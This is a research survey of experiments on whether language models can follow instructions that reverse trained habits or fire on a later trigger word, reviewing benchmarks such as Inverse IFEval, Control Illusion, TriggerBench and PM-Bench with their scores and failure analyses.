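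Terra failed even though it could read the swaps. When Lee asked it only to list who swapped with whom, and had a simple program apply the swaps in order, Terra listed all 5,000 correctly and the program solved every document. In ordinary conversation, recognising updates seems to be harder than combining them, because there are few updates but each takes more judgement to recognise. On 150 questions about what was currently true in long chats, Terra scored 94.7% alone and 86.0% with the program.

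## Experiments with instructions that reverse a trained habit

Keeping track of a mode is useful only if the model can then reply in the way the mode requires. Researchers can test that ability separately by giving the model, in a single request, an instruction that goes against a trained habit and something to apply it to. The model has no trigger to detect and nothing to remember, so a failure must have another cause. The model may be unable to do what the instruction requires, it may be able to but keep to its habit, or it may follow a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction that the tester didn't intend. Evidence about habit matters most for the marmalade rule, because any chatbot can write a question and a user can word the rule clearly.

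### Early tests, from 2022 and 2023

In 2022 a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, offered money for examples of the rare tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McenzieKenzie, 2023) presents 11 datasets from the contest and identifies four likely causes. One is that a model may repeat a sequence it has memorised instead of following the prompt's instructions, and larger models have memorised more sequences. In one task, the prompt redefined π as 462 and then asked for its first digit, so the correct answer was "4", not "3". In another, the model had to end a well-known saying with an unexpected word, completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder".

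*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reported that on six of the eleven tasks, performance fell with model size and then rose again in the largest models. After researchers added a single worked example to the prompt, no task showed a steady decline with size. When the models also wrote out intermediate reasoning, performance on many of the U-shaped tasks instead rose with size. This is evidence that the models weren't incapable of the tasks. It doesn't settle whether the original failures came from habit or misunderstanding, because an example both makes an instruction clearer and gives the model something to imitate.

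*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with one assumption changed. One was addition in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. The models had some success but did consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. Simple control questions checked whether the models had understood the changed assumption, so an unclear instruction is a less likely explanation. Lack of practice is a better one, since a person who understands base 9 well would also make more mistakes in it than in base 10.

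Wei and colleagues, in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, gave models examples with flipped labels, so that praise was labeled "negative" and complaints "positive". Small models kept using the labels' normal meanings, while the largest ones learned to follow the flipped examples. Models that had also been trained to follow instructions were worse at this than the same models without that training. At least in 2023, training models to follow instructions also strengthened a habit that an instruction might need to override.

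*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes tests of the 2023 version of ChatGPT in a simple game with ten boxes and ten keys. After a series of steps, the model had to list 20 facts, such as whether box 3 was open, and mark each one "True" or "False". In one version, Yang swapped the two values, so "True" meant a box had not been opened. Some prompts used plain names such as "OPENED" for the facts, and others used random strings of characters. The table shows how often the model got all 20 right, from 50 trials per setting.

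| Worked examples in the prompt | Plain names, normal values | Plain names, swapped values | Random names, normal values | Random names, swapped values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 6% | 19% | 19% |
| 3 | 34% | 2% | 22% | 14% |
| 5 | 36% | 2% | 52% | 12% |

ChatGPT always performed better with the swapped values when the names were random. Unlike the word "opened", a random string has no meaning for the swapped rule to contradict. By the same logic, an invented word such as "flurbish" might be an easier trigger than a real one such as "marmalade".

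ChatGPT mostly applied the reversed rule, but not reliably enough to get a full list of 20 facts right. It already had trouble keeping track of the game under normal values, where it got the whole list right in at most 52% of trials. Under swapped values, it marked 69% to 89% of the individual facts correctly, whereas a model that ignored the swap would have scored 0%. At 89% per fact, with independent errors, only about 10% of lists would be perfect, which is close to the 12% in the last cell of the table. The best models of late 2026 can track far longer sequences.

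### Inverse IFEval: eight habits to override

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of this kind. It is named after IFEval, an older benchmark of ordinary instructions such as word limits. Zhang, Lei and colleagues reversed each of the conventions that people follow when they write example answers for post-training. Experts wrote the first questions, language models produced more in the same style, and people checked the results. The benchmark has 1,012 questions from 23 subject areas, half in English and half in Chinese.

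| Type | Questions | Habit it goes against | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 90 | Assuming that the question is sound | Two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day. How many in 20 days: 1516, 1517, 1518 or 1519? (It is 1520.) |
| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | Spelling correctly | Explain traffic lights in three sentences, with one typo in the first, two in the next and three in the last |
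| Code without comments | 198 | Explaining code | Write a command that exports a MySQL database, with no comments |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 82 | Using lists and paragraphs | Give ten pieces of fitness advice with no list and no paragraph breaks |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Being right | Answer ten easy questions, but get only five right |
| Instructional induction | 154 | Applying the standard solution | Abby runs at 3 metres per second and Bob at 5, both to the end of a 400-metre path. How far does each run? |
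| Mid-turn instruction modification | 108 | Expecting instructions to stay the same | Several questions about gemstones, each withdrawn in turn, and then: how many sides has a triangle? |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | Giving the true answer | Using only a passage that credits H.G. Wells with *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, say who wrote it |

Zhang and colleagues compare their questions, such as requests for text with typos, to the puzzles in an IQ test, which are useless in themselves but are meant to measure a general ability.

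Language models judged the replies against a scoring guide for each question. Zhang and colleagues compared several judges with human experts and picked the most accurate one for each type of question. This selection and better judging prompts raised accuracy from 88% to 98%.

The table gives scores for eight of the 22 models, all from 2025. The last three columns cover the English questions only.

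| Model | Overall, English | Overall, Chinese | Deliberately incorrect answers | Question correction | Code without comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 75.7% | 76.5% | 78.9% | 56.7% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5-high | 73.7% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6% | 74.5% | 86.0% | 53.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning | 67.2% | 73.8% | 90.3% | 29.6% | 80.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.6% | 60.0% | 32.6% | 65.9% | 85.0% |
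| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 54.2% | 70.6% | 58.4% | 5.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 40.3% | 43.3% | 21.9% | 34.8% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4% | 35.9% | 28.7% | 17.8% | 72.0% |

In *Inverse IFEval* (2025), OpenAI's o3, set to high reasoning effort, came first in both languages. An earlier version of the paper reported a score of 0% for DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately incorrect answers in English, but the published version reports 28.7%.

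Models that did well on ordinary instructions didn't always do well on reversed ones. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B ranked fifth on IFEval, which tests ordinary instructions, but near the bottom on reversed instructions. There, the reasoning version scored 14 points higher in English and 27 points higher in Chinese. When asked for deliberately incorrect answers in Chinese, it scored 94.6%, compared with 20.4% for the non-reasoning version. Zhang and colleagues also switched reasoning on and off in one of ByteDance's models, and it did best with reasoning on.

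A reasoning model can work out the correct answers, decide which ones to get wrong, and check a draft before replying, whereas a model without reasoning has to commit to each answer as it writes. Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, though they didn't test it directly. If it is right, a reasoning model under the marmalade rule could check its draft for statements and rewrite them as questions.

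Models evidently drop some habits much more easily than others. When asked to write code without comments, the non-reasoning Qwen3-235B scored higher than o3. Programmers often ask for bare code, so training data presumably contains many such requests, and the models may already be familiar with this instruction. Deliberately wrong answers are probably rarer in the data, and they conflict with training that rewards accuracy.

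### What the wrong replies look like

The preprint of *Inverse IFEval* includes examples of failed replies with different causes. Claude 4 Opus, answering the traffic-light question, gave up correct spelling as instructed but misspelled four words in the last sentence instead of three. In another task, it had to add the letter "b" to the end of every word in a description of China's Grand Canal. This new and pointless rule conflicts with almost everything the model has read, yet it followed the rule for most of the text, missing a few words, including "facilitated" and "cultural". The benchmark counts that as a failure, just as it would if the model had ignored the rule.

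ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 is a better example of habit. It was supposed to answer five easy questions and get only one right, but it got all five right. The wording is still somewhat ambiguous, because "you can only answer 1 correctly" could be a prediction about the model instead of an instruction to it.

In a third case, the model's response was arguably acceptable. The prompt asked for 23 high-protein foods and forbade "bullet point format". GPT-OSS-120B used a numbered list, and the judge marked it wrong. Whoever wrote the prompt probably wanted to avoid lists of any kind, but a numbered list has no bullet points. A tester of the marmalade rule could run into the same problem with a reply like "You'd like six minutes, wouldn't you?", which is phrased as a question but gives the answer.

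To find out how much the models could do at their best, the researchers sampled up to 32 replies per question and kept the one with the highest score. With 32 attempts, four of five models came close to 90% or passed it. They concluded that the tasks are within the models' ability. That seems right, but 32 attempts make for a generous test. If a model follows an instruction only 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

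1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.97.

So the result shows that, on most questions, the model can follow the instruction at least some of the time, though it may still have a strong habit of doing something else. That habit would matter to a chatbot user, who sees one reply rather than the best of 32.

### Scores for newer models

ByteDance, whose Seed team co-wrote the benchmark, has since used it to compare its models with competitors'. The team's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports scores of 80.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 78.9% for GPT-5 and 70.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports 79.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 72.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 72.3% for GPT-5.2. The highest score in either document is 80.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 3 Pro.

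GPT-5.2 appears to be worse than GPT-5, but the scores come from separate rounds of testing, and GPT-5's score is several points higher in the model card than in the original paper. Small differences between models therefore don't mean much. The best score rose from about 76% to about 81%, which is modest progress for several months of model development. All these models are roughly a year older than the strongest ones of December 2026, so current scores may well be higher. Some of the remaining errors may be disputes over what the question meant, which better models wouldn't fix.

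The newer model card also breaks down results from an in-house test of 912 Chinese instructions by type of instruction. Seed2.0 Pro scored 88.2% on conditional rules, such as one requiring a shop's chatbot to make sure it has a customer's gender and foot length. It scored only 46.0% on formatting rules, such as ending every sentence with a cute emoji. The scoring may be stricter for some types than for others, but the "if this, then that" form of the marmalade rule apparently doesn't cause most of the difficulty, at least when the condition and the request are close together.

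### Familiar problems with a changed condition

Reasoning doesn't help on every Inverse IFEval task. On question correction in English, Qwen3-235B scored 34.8% without reasoning and 5.9% with it. The smaller Qwen3-30B fell from 27.0% to 11.1% with reasoning, and both models showed the same drop in Chinese.

One of the preprint's examples suggests why. A cup full of water weighs 150 grams, and 100 grams after someone pours out two thirds of the water. The model has to choose the weight of the empty cup from 25, 35, 45 and 55 grams. Claude 4 Opus correctly worked out 75 grams, noticed that this wasn't an option, and chose 45 as a reasonable middle value, so it could clearly spot the mistake. Reasoning models get much of their training on problems with checkable answers, where choosing an option always beats choosing none, and that may have taught them to choose one even when none is correct.

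But guessing here is hardly a failure to follow instructions. Although rejecting all four options would be sensible, the user never asks the model to do so or says that it may. A student in an exam might well guess too.

The instructional induction questions are a fairer test because the request is explicit. They look like standard exercises but ask for something simpler. In one, Abby and Bob both run to the end of the path, so each runs 400 metres whatever their speeds. English scores on this type ranged from 38.1% to 70.6%. Reasoning had no consistent effect on Qwen3-235B's score, which fell from 46.8% to 40.3% in English and rose from 57.6% to 63.2% in Chinese.

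In the most extreme example, Claude 4 Opus was given a physics problem that listed a car's properties, including its weight of 1,500 kilograms, and was asked for the car's weight. It set up equations with air resistance, solved them numerically and answered 91 kilograms, which is absurd for a car. However, the problem's other figures are inconsistent, so a model might reasonably conclude that it was supposed to work something out. A constant acceleration of 3 metres per second squared from rest would take the car 150 metres in 10 seconds, but the distance given is 127 metres.

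Another benchmark, MathIF (2026), tests whether reasoning models follow a user's constraints while solving mathematics problems. According to the summary in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026), better mathematical reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model better at following constraints, and models may solve the problem while ignoring the constraint. Similarly, a model given the marmalade rule may focus on how long to boil an egg and get the time right, but fail to phrase the answer as a question.

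### Knowing the right answer and giving another

A wrong answer to a reversed question is hard to interpret on its own. When a model has to choose an incorrect option, one that doesn't know the correct option will often appear to obey. Farajidizaji and Raina get around this by asking every question twice, once normally and once with a reversed instruction. They used three tasks:

- In multiple-choice questions, the model had to pick an incorrect option.
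- In sentiment classification, it had to call a positive text negative and a negative text positive.
- In arithmetic word problems, it had to return twice the correct answer.

Each task had three datasets and three wordings of the instruction. The models were five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion weights, with reasoning switched off.

Their main measure is the instruction-following failure rate. It counts only the questions that a model answers correctly under the normal instruction, and gives the share of those on which it repeats the correct answer under the reversed one:

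failure rate = P(correct answer under the reversed instruction | correct answer under the normal instruction).

Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right. If it is told to choose a wrong answer and still gives the right one on 60 of those 80, its failure rate is 60/80, or 75%. The results below are for one dataset from each task, averaged over the three wordings.

| Size in billions of weights | School science, multiple choice | Sentiment of film reviews | Arithmetic |
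|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 79.8% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 36.1% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 | 20.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 | 0.5% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The 2-billion-weight model answered 80% of the science questions correctly but kept giving correct answers when told not to. The largest model almost never did this. On reading comprehension, it failed to change its answers about 4% of the time, compared with 96% for the smallest model. This is the opposite of the inverse scaling that researchers saw in 2022. By 2026, an open model far smaller than any leading chatbot could pick a wrong answer on request nearly every time, even without writing out its reasoning.

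A model can have a low failure rate without following the instruction. Picking options at random would repeat the correct one 25% of the time, or 50% of the time with two sentiment labels. The 9-billion-weight model's 20.1% on science questions is therefore only slightly better than guessing, while 0.5% is much better. In arithmetic, any number other than the original answer counts as a success, including a failed attempt at doubling, which may overstate how well the small models follow the instruction. The smallest model's arithmetic result is also based on very few questions, because it originally solved only about 16 of the 180 problems.

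Wording mattered a great deal for models in the middle of the size range. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9-billion-weight model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. With a spread that wide, the model must have obeyed at least one wording more than 90% of the time and mostly failed with the others. It could therefore reverse labels, but only reliably with some wordings. For the largest model, the standard deviation on the same sentences was about one point.

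The cause of failure is less certain for the smallest models. In the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina took the answer directly from the model's probabilities for the first token. The model had to find the correct answer and replace it with another in a single pass through the network, without writing out any intermediate steps. A small network may be unable to do both, but Farajidizaji and Raina leave the question open. They also point out that the largest model did worse than the next largest at doubling answers in one arithmetic dataset (17.7% against 5.2%), so a larger model doesn't always follow the instruction better.

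### When two instructions conflict

The marmalade rule conflicts with an unwritten habit. Sometimes a written instruction also supports the habit, for example when a company's system message requires plain statements and a user asks for questions. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how models handle two instructions that can't both be followed. The six models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were from 2024 or earlier, so the exact numbers are out of date.

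The experiment combined 100 simple writing tasks with six pairs of opposing constraints, such as English or French, all capitals or all lower case, and at least 300 words or fewer than 50. The system message contained one constraint, and the user message contained the task and the opposite constraint. Companies such as OpenAI intend models to follow the system message when the two conflict. Using both orders of each pair gave 1,200 prompts, and longer versions of these prompts were used to test whether more detail changed the results.

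The models obeyed a constraint 75% to 91% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When there were two, they obeyed the one in the system message in only 10% to 46% of replies, depending on the model. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message helped somewhat, with GPT-4o reaching 64% on the simple prompts. The models could evidently follow each constraint alone, so inability explains little of the drop when there were two.

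The failures also tended to favor the user's constraint. Among replies that satisfied exactly one of the two constraints, Geng and colleagues found that a small Qwen model followed the system message only 14% of the time. OpenAI's standards give the system message priority, but this bias might help a user who has just set up a trigger-word rule.

To measure the models' own preferences, Geng and colleagues put both constraints in the user message, gave neither priority, and averaged over the two possible orders. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of replies that follow each constraint, the bias is

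(R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂).

A bias of 0 means no preference, and a bias of 0.5 means the model follows one constraint three times as often as the other. Many of the biases were larger than 0.5. All six models preferred lower case to capitals, at least ten sentences to fewer than five, and leaving out a given keyword to including it. Their preferences differed on other pairs. For instance, the small Qwen model strongly preferred short texts, while the smaller of two Llama models preferred long ones.

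The models often followed these biases instead of the assigned priority. Geng and colleagues suggest that the preference for lower case comes from the training text, which is mostly lower case. A mode that required capitals would then be at a disadvantage compared with a lower-case mode, even if a model could carry out both perfectly well when nothing conflicted with them.

Two contradictory instructions are a deliberately unclear request, and a good assistant might point out the conflict. The models rarely did, at rates ranging from 0.1% for the small Qwen model to 20.3% for the larger Llama. When GPT-4o mentioned the conflict, it almost never followed the lower-priority constraint alone, but about half of those replies satisfied neither constraint.

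Geng and colleagues also put both constraints in a single message and gave them sources of different social rank instead of system and user roles. One constraint came from a chief executive and the other from an intern, or one had the support of 90% of experts and the other of a minority. GPT-4o mini followed the higher-ranked source in 70% of clear-cut replies with the chief executive and 78% with the expert majority, compared with 48% for the system message. Geng and colleagues conclude that models respond more strongly to social rank than to message roles. The evidence is convincing for GPT-4o mini but less so for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because they varied both the order of the constraints and which one had the higher rank, a model unaffected by rank should score about 50%. Claude scored 32% with the chief executive and 37% with a *Nature* paper against a personal blog. It scored above 50%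 only with the expert majority, at 62%.

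## Experiments with triggers that come later in the conversation

In the tests of reversed habits, the instruction and the task arrive together. But a user might explain the marmalade rule in the first message and not write "marmalade" until forty messages later, after discussing other things. Responding to the word then takes prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later. Researchers have tested this in language models using methods that psychologists developed for people.

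### Prospective memory in people

*The effects of implementation intentions on prospective memory* divides remembering to do something later into two components. The prospective component is remembering that something must be done, and the retrospective component is remembering what it is. A chatbot that can describe the marmalade rule but responds to "Marmalade." with a paragraph about breakfast has the retrospective component but not the prospective one.

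The usual laboratory task uses a trigger-word rule. *Prior experience with target encounter affects attention allocation and prospective memory performance* describes a version in which participants judge whether strings of letters are real words, and press a special key if they see a certain word, such as "box". They have to notice "box" for themselves while they are busy judging the words.

Psychologists also call a cue focal if people have to process it anyway to do their main task, as *Transparent Meta-Analysis* explains. "Box" is focal when the task is to judge whether it's a word, because people have to read it to decide. The colour of a toy isn't focal for someone sorting toys by type. "Marmalade" is roughly focal for a chatbot, which has to process the user's words to answer them. A rule like "switch whenever my message has an odd number of words" uses a non-focal cue and would probably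 be much harder to follow.

### A trigger phrase in 2024

In *Beyond Prompts*, Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues (2024) tested trigger phrases directly. They held one long conversation with each model, mixing messages from eleven kinds of task. In one task, the user told the model to say "Here is a tissue for you" whenever they sneezed with "Achooo!". The user then sneezed three times, with unrelated messages in between.

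This was one of the easiest tasks. Most failures happened when the conversation had grown too long for the instruction to fit in the model's input. When the messages were spread over 500,000 tokens, GPT-4 Turbo, which had an input limit of 128,000 tokens, responded to none of the triggers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had a limit of a million, responded to eight of nine.

Models had far more trouble when the user asked them to add a famous quotation to a specific later reply, such as the third one after the request. They often added it one reply too early or too late. Like a toggle rule, and unlike a set/reset rule, this task requires counting.

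In one version of the sneezing task, the later sneezes read "Achoo!", with one "o" too few. A system built on Claude 3 Opus correctly objected that this wasn't the agreed trigger. The tissue rule is easier than a mode switch because each sneeze affects only one reply. The scoring also covered only replies to triggers, so it couldn't detect false alarms.

### TriggerBench

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on something the user mentioned earlier. Each of its 1,265 tasks begins with a remark from the user, such as that their cello is in the trunk of the taxi. The conversation then moves on to other topics. When the user later says that the taxi has arrived, a good assistant reminds them about the cello. The standard conversations average about 16 messages and 2,500 tokens, and longer versions have about 40,000 tokens.

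The cello example belongs to a group of tasks about objects and situations that the user may forget. Other tasks involve deadlines, interrupted work, temporary shortcuts in software, and personal rules, such as never spending more than 50 dollars on a takeaway.

Tasks come in up to three variants. In the clean variant, the last message contains only the trigger. The overloaded variant adds an unrelated question, such as whether to buy flowers for the cello teacher. In the negative variant, the model should say nothing, either because the driver has already mentioned the cello or because the takeaway costs only 25 dollars. The deadline and interrupted-work tasks have no negative variant. The table shows how often five of the models did the right thing in the standard conversations.

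| Model | Clean: reminded the user | Overloaded: reminded the user | Negative: stayed quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort responded to nearly all clean triggers and 92% of overloaded ones. But in the negative cases, where it should not have applied the rule, it correctly refrained only 44% of the time. Reasoning raised its score on overloaded triggers by 27 points but barely changed its score on negative cases.

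The instructions given to the models explain some of this. Those for everyday tasks listed the kinds of problem to watch for, including forgotten objects and rules about to be broken, and stated that a reminder was better than letting the user forget. The models therefore had more help than "spontaneous" suggests, and a reason to speak up when in doubt.

GPT-4o scored 41 points lower when the trigger came with another request. Similarly, if a user writes "Marmalade. Also, how long should I boil an egg?", a model may answer the question about the egg and miss the trigger word.

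### Recalling a fact and acting on it

To test whether the models had lost the information, Zhang and colleagues wrote 440 direct questions, such as "Where did you put the laptop charger?", and asked them at the end of the same conversations. GPT-4o answered at least 98% correctly, even with 100,000 tokens of conversation. Without being asked, it acted on the same information over 90% of the time when it saw only the remark and the trigger, but under 40% of the time at 100,000 tokens. The same rate for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B fell from 96% to 44%.

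This is another example of the recall-compliance gap, but the comparison is uneven because a question about the charger identifies what to look for, while "I've packed up and I'm leaving" doesn't. In the second case, the model has to search its input for anything that might matter and then decide whether the user would want to hear about it.

That decision accounts for many of the misses. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "hyper-vigilant" and not to worry about being annoying, its score on a sample of 260 tasks rose from 60% to 88% for clean triggers and from 19% to 65% for overloaded ones. The model and the conversations were the same, so GPT-4o must have been able to make most of the connections under the ordinary instructions too, but either didn't look for them or didn't mention them.

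### Explicit requests and repeated words

With a trigger-word rule, unlike with the cello remark, the user says outright what the model should do, and the trigger repeats a word from the rule. Both differences help the model, and TriggerBench has evidence on each.

For the first, Zhang and colleagues changed only the opening remark, adding a request such as "give me a heads-up" if the user seemed to have forgotten. The request didn't specify the trigger. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores on clean triggers and the share of tasks in which the original remark and the trigger shared no significant word.

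| Kind of task | No shared words | 2,500 tokens, remark only | 2,500 tokens, explicit request | 40,000 tokens, remark only | 40,000 tokens, explicit request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and situations | 94% | 57.4% | 100.0% | 31.5% | 80.6% |
| Deadlines | 98% | 58.7% | 81.1% | 25.9% | 58.0% |
| Interrupted work | 96% | 96.4% | 98.2% | 73.2% | 89.3% |
| Personal rules | 5% | 96.2% | 99.2% | 90.2% | 98.5% |

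The explicit request raised GPT-4.1 from 57% to 100% on objects and situations. It helped in every row and at both lengths, though GPT-4.1 still missed many deadlines. *ProEvent* (2026), a benchmark of assistants that manage a user's timetable, also reports that GPT-5.1 often failed when instructions were embedded in natural, narrative dialogue.

Personal rules include if-then rules, bans such as spending limits, and rules that allow one thing only after another. They are the only tasks in which the trigger usually repeats words from the remark. For example, if the rule forbids takeaway orders over 50 dollars, a request to order sushi for 85 dollars shares "order" and "dollars" with it. GPT-4o's score on these tasks stayed at about 90% at 100,000 tokens, while its scores on the other everyday tasks collapsed.

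In another experiment, Qwen3-235B had to solve a competition mathematics problem between the remark and the trigger. Solving the problem took about 19,000 tokens on average. The model then acted on 98.7% of the personal rules, but on only 40.0% of the remarks about objects and situations and 26.3% of the deadlines.

Zhang and colleagues say the shared words cause the difference by leading the model's attention back to the rule. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by rewording the triggers for the same rules. Personal rules also state what the user must or mustn't do, which makes them more like explicit requests. Interrupted work had almost no shared words but scored just as well as personal rules in the short conversations, so repetition seems to matter mainly over long distances.

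A verbatim trigger word should therefore be one of the easier cases. The marmalade rule is an explicit request, and its trigger is the exact word the user defined. The closest match in TriggerBench is a personal rule with an explicit request. In that category, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without written reasoning, caught 131 of 133 clean triggers at 40,000 tokens. Any difficulty with the marmalade rule is more likely to come from changing style, maintaining the new style, or false alarms than from missing the trigger.

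The rule would be harder to follow if the user described the trigger instead of naming it, as in "when I start to sound bored, ask me questions". The model would have to judge every message against that description. Putting the trigger in a message that also contains other content would make the rule harder to follow too. When the message included a second request, GPT-4.1's score on explicit personal rules at 40,000 tokens fell from 98.5% to 83.5%. Some triggers don't appear in the user's words. *Before You Continue* (2026) tests whether assistants notice that a user is about to do something too early or too late, when the only trigger is the time that has passed.

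### Scenarios and marks from language models

Zhang and colleagues wrote 82 scenarios by hand and had a language model produce many more in the same style. After screening, 488 remained. GPT-4.1 had to pass each scenario when it saw only the remark and the trigger, which removed scenarios that made no sense. It also had to fail each one when it saw only the trigger, which removed scenarios it could pass by guessing.

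The screening makes the results easier to interpret, since a failure in a long conversation is unlikely to be due to an unsolvable task. But it also means that one model's output determines which reminders count as sensible. In most of the scenarios, an earlier remark, such as one about a cello in a trunk, turns out to matter, whereas most things people mention to a chatbot never matter again. A model that brings up every earlier detail will therefore look better in such a test than in ordinary use.

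GPT-4o then judged the replies. Two of the researchers also judged 104 of them, and GPT-4o agreed with one researcher on 94% and with the other on 93%. The researchers agreed with each other on every overloaded reply and on 22 of the 24 negative ones. Errors of this size can't explain the gap between GPT-5.2's 98% and 44%, but they could easily account for a difference of two or three points between models.

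GPT-4o marked each reply yes or no, depending on whether it contained the expected reminder. For cases in which the situation has changed, *ProMemAgent* (2026) instead sorts replies by whether they still pursue the old intention, follow up suitably on the change, or do neither. After the driver has mentioned the cello, "Good, and is the bow in the case?" would be a reasonable follow-up, but a yes-or-no judge might count it as a false alarm.

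### Keeping a rule in mind within one reply

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested rules that a program can check, such as using no commas or ending with a set phrase, so the experiment needed no model judges. Mittal describes it as a test of prospective memory, but the rule and the task arrive in the same message, with no later trigger for the model to notice. The experiment therefore measures whether the model still follows a rule while it writes a single reply.

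Mittal tested o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B using over 8,000 prompts. A basic prompt might ask for an essay in capital letters. Mittal then added other work, such as a trivia question, one to five mathematics problems or an article to summarise. The models followed 86% to 89% of the rules without the extra work. Mittal summarises the drop with extra work as 2 to 21 percentage points, but in the detailed results under strict marking, it ranges from 1 point, for Llama with a trivia question, to 19.5 points, for o4-mini with five mathematics problems.

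Rules about the end of the reply were among the weakest. Adding one mathematics problem cut DeepSeek's success at ending with the required phrase by 50 points, and the other two models' by 17. Bans on commas or particular words held up well, losing at most 11 points. Mittal thinks this is because a ban applies at every word, while a required ending comes up only after hundreds of tokens about something else. By that reasoning, "answer only in questions" should be fairly robust because it applies to every sentence, and "finish each reply with a question" should be weaker.

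There were only six prompts for each type of rule, so the figures are rough. The design may also make models look worse at following rules about endings than they are. The extra problem came after the original request, so a model could end its essay with the required phrase and then solve the problem. The program would mark that wrong, even though the model had arguably done what the user asked.

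In a second version, Mittal put the rule under a heading in capitals and ended the prompt with a reminder to follow it. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, often higher than when the model had no extra work. The reminder may not explain the whole increase, because this version also dropped the original writing task, which left the model with less to do and made it clear what the rule covered. Following a rule also lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 6 to 10 points.

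Repeating the marmalade rule alongside the trigger would probably help in the same way, but it would defeat the purpose of having a trigger word.

### False alarms

Most tests of delayed instructions look for missed triggers. Psychologists have paid more attention to the opposite mistake, called a commission error. Mello, Matos and Albuquerque (2024), in *The role of cue salience in prospective memory commission errors*, define it as carrying out an intention when it isn't relevant or is no longer needed. *Dissociating sub-processes of aftereffects of completed intentions* describes how experimenters provoke such errors by telling participants that the special-key task is over, continuing with the main task, and showing the old cue again. They also show unusual symbols that were never cues, to separate a reaction to the old cue from surprise. A tester could do the same with a chatbot by cancelling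 the marmalade rule and later writing "Marmalade." on a line by itself.

In TriggerBench, Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce GPT-5.2's unneeded reminders by telling it to stay silent unless a reminder was absolutely necessary. On their smaller sample, correct silence rose from 42% to 55%, but success on overloaded triggers fell from 92% to 57%. An instruction to be vigilant had the reverse effect on GPT-4o, lowering its correct silence from 88% to 53%. Changing the instructions made the models more or less willing to speak, but not much better at recognizing when a reminder was needed.

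The negative personal rules are the closest thing in TriggerBench to a request for a marmalade recipe. For example, a 25-dollar order uses the same vocabulary as the 50-dollar limit but doesn't break it. With an explicit request and 40,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 caught 98.5% of the real triggers and stayed quiet in 75.9% of these negative cases, so it did much better when a rule applied than when it didn't.

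Even a low false-alarm rate can do a lot of damage if the trigger is a common word. Let s be the share of its uses that are real signals, h the share of signals that the model acts on, and f the share of other uses that it acts on by mistake. The share of its switches that are correct is then

hs / (hs + f(1 − s)).

If one use of "marmalade" in ten is a signal, and the model acts on 98% of signals and 10% of other uses, only about 52% of its switches are correct. An invented word such as "flurbish" avoids most of this problem, because hardly anyone would write it for another reason. False alarms also do more harm in a mode switch than in TriggerBench. An unneeded reminder about a cello wastes one sentence, but a wrongly triggered mode affects every reply until the user notices and switches it off.

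Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, count both kinds of mistake, and they score them with a program. Their benchmark adapts Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to test prospective memory. The model lives through a simulated week of 80 steps, such as making breakfast, and at each step it chooses from a menu which delayed tasks to carry out. There are 81 tasks to perform and 74 decoys, and messages during the week cancel or change some of the tasks. The main score, F1, is

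F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of tasks done at the right step, FP the number of wrong actions and FN the number of misses. A model that selects everything therefore scores badly, and so does one that selects nothing.

The eight models averaged 60.0% without help. When the software nudged them every 30 simulated minutes to check for news, they did better on tasks that depended on the clock (60% on time instead of 46%), but their wrong actions rose from 199 to 489 and their average score fell to 57.8%. They did best when each model could decide whether to have these nudges, averaging 65.1%, with GPT-5.4 scoring 79.1%. Models did worst on tasks whose cue was in a hidden source, such as a parcel tracker, because they had to think of checking it, which a trigger word in the user's message never requires. Changed tasks were also difficult, with no set-up reaching 50%.

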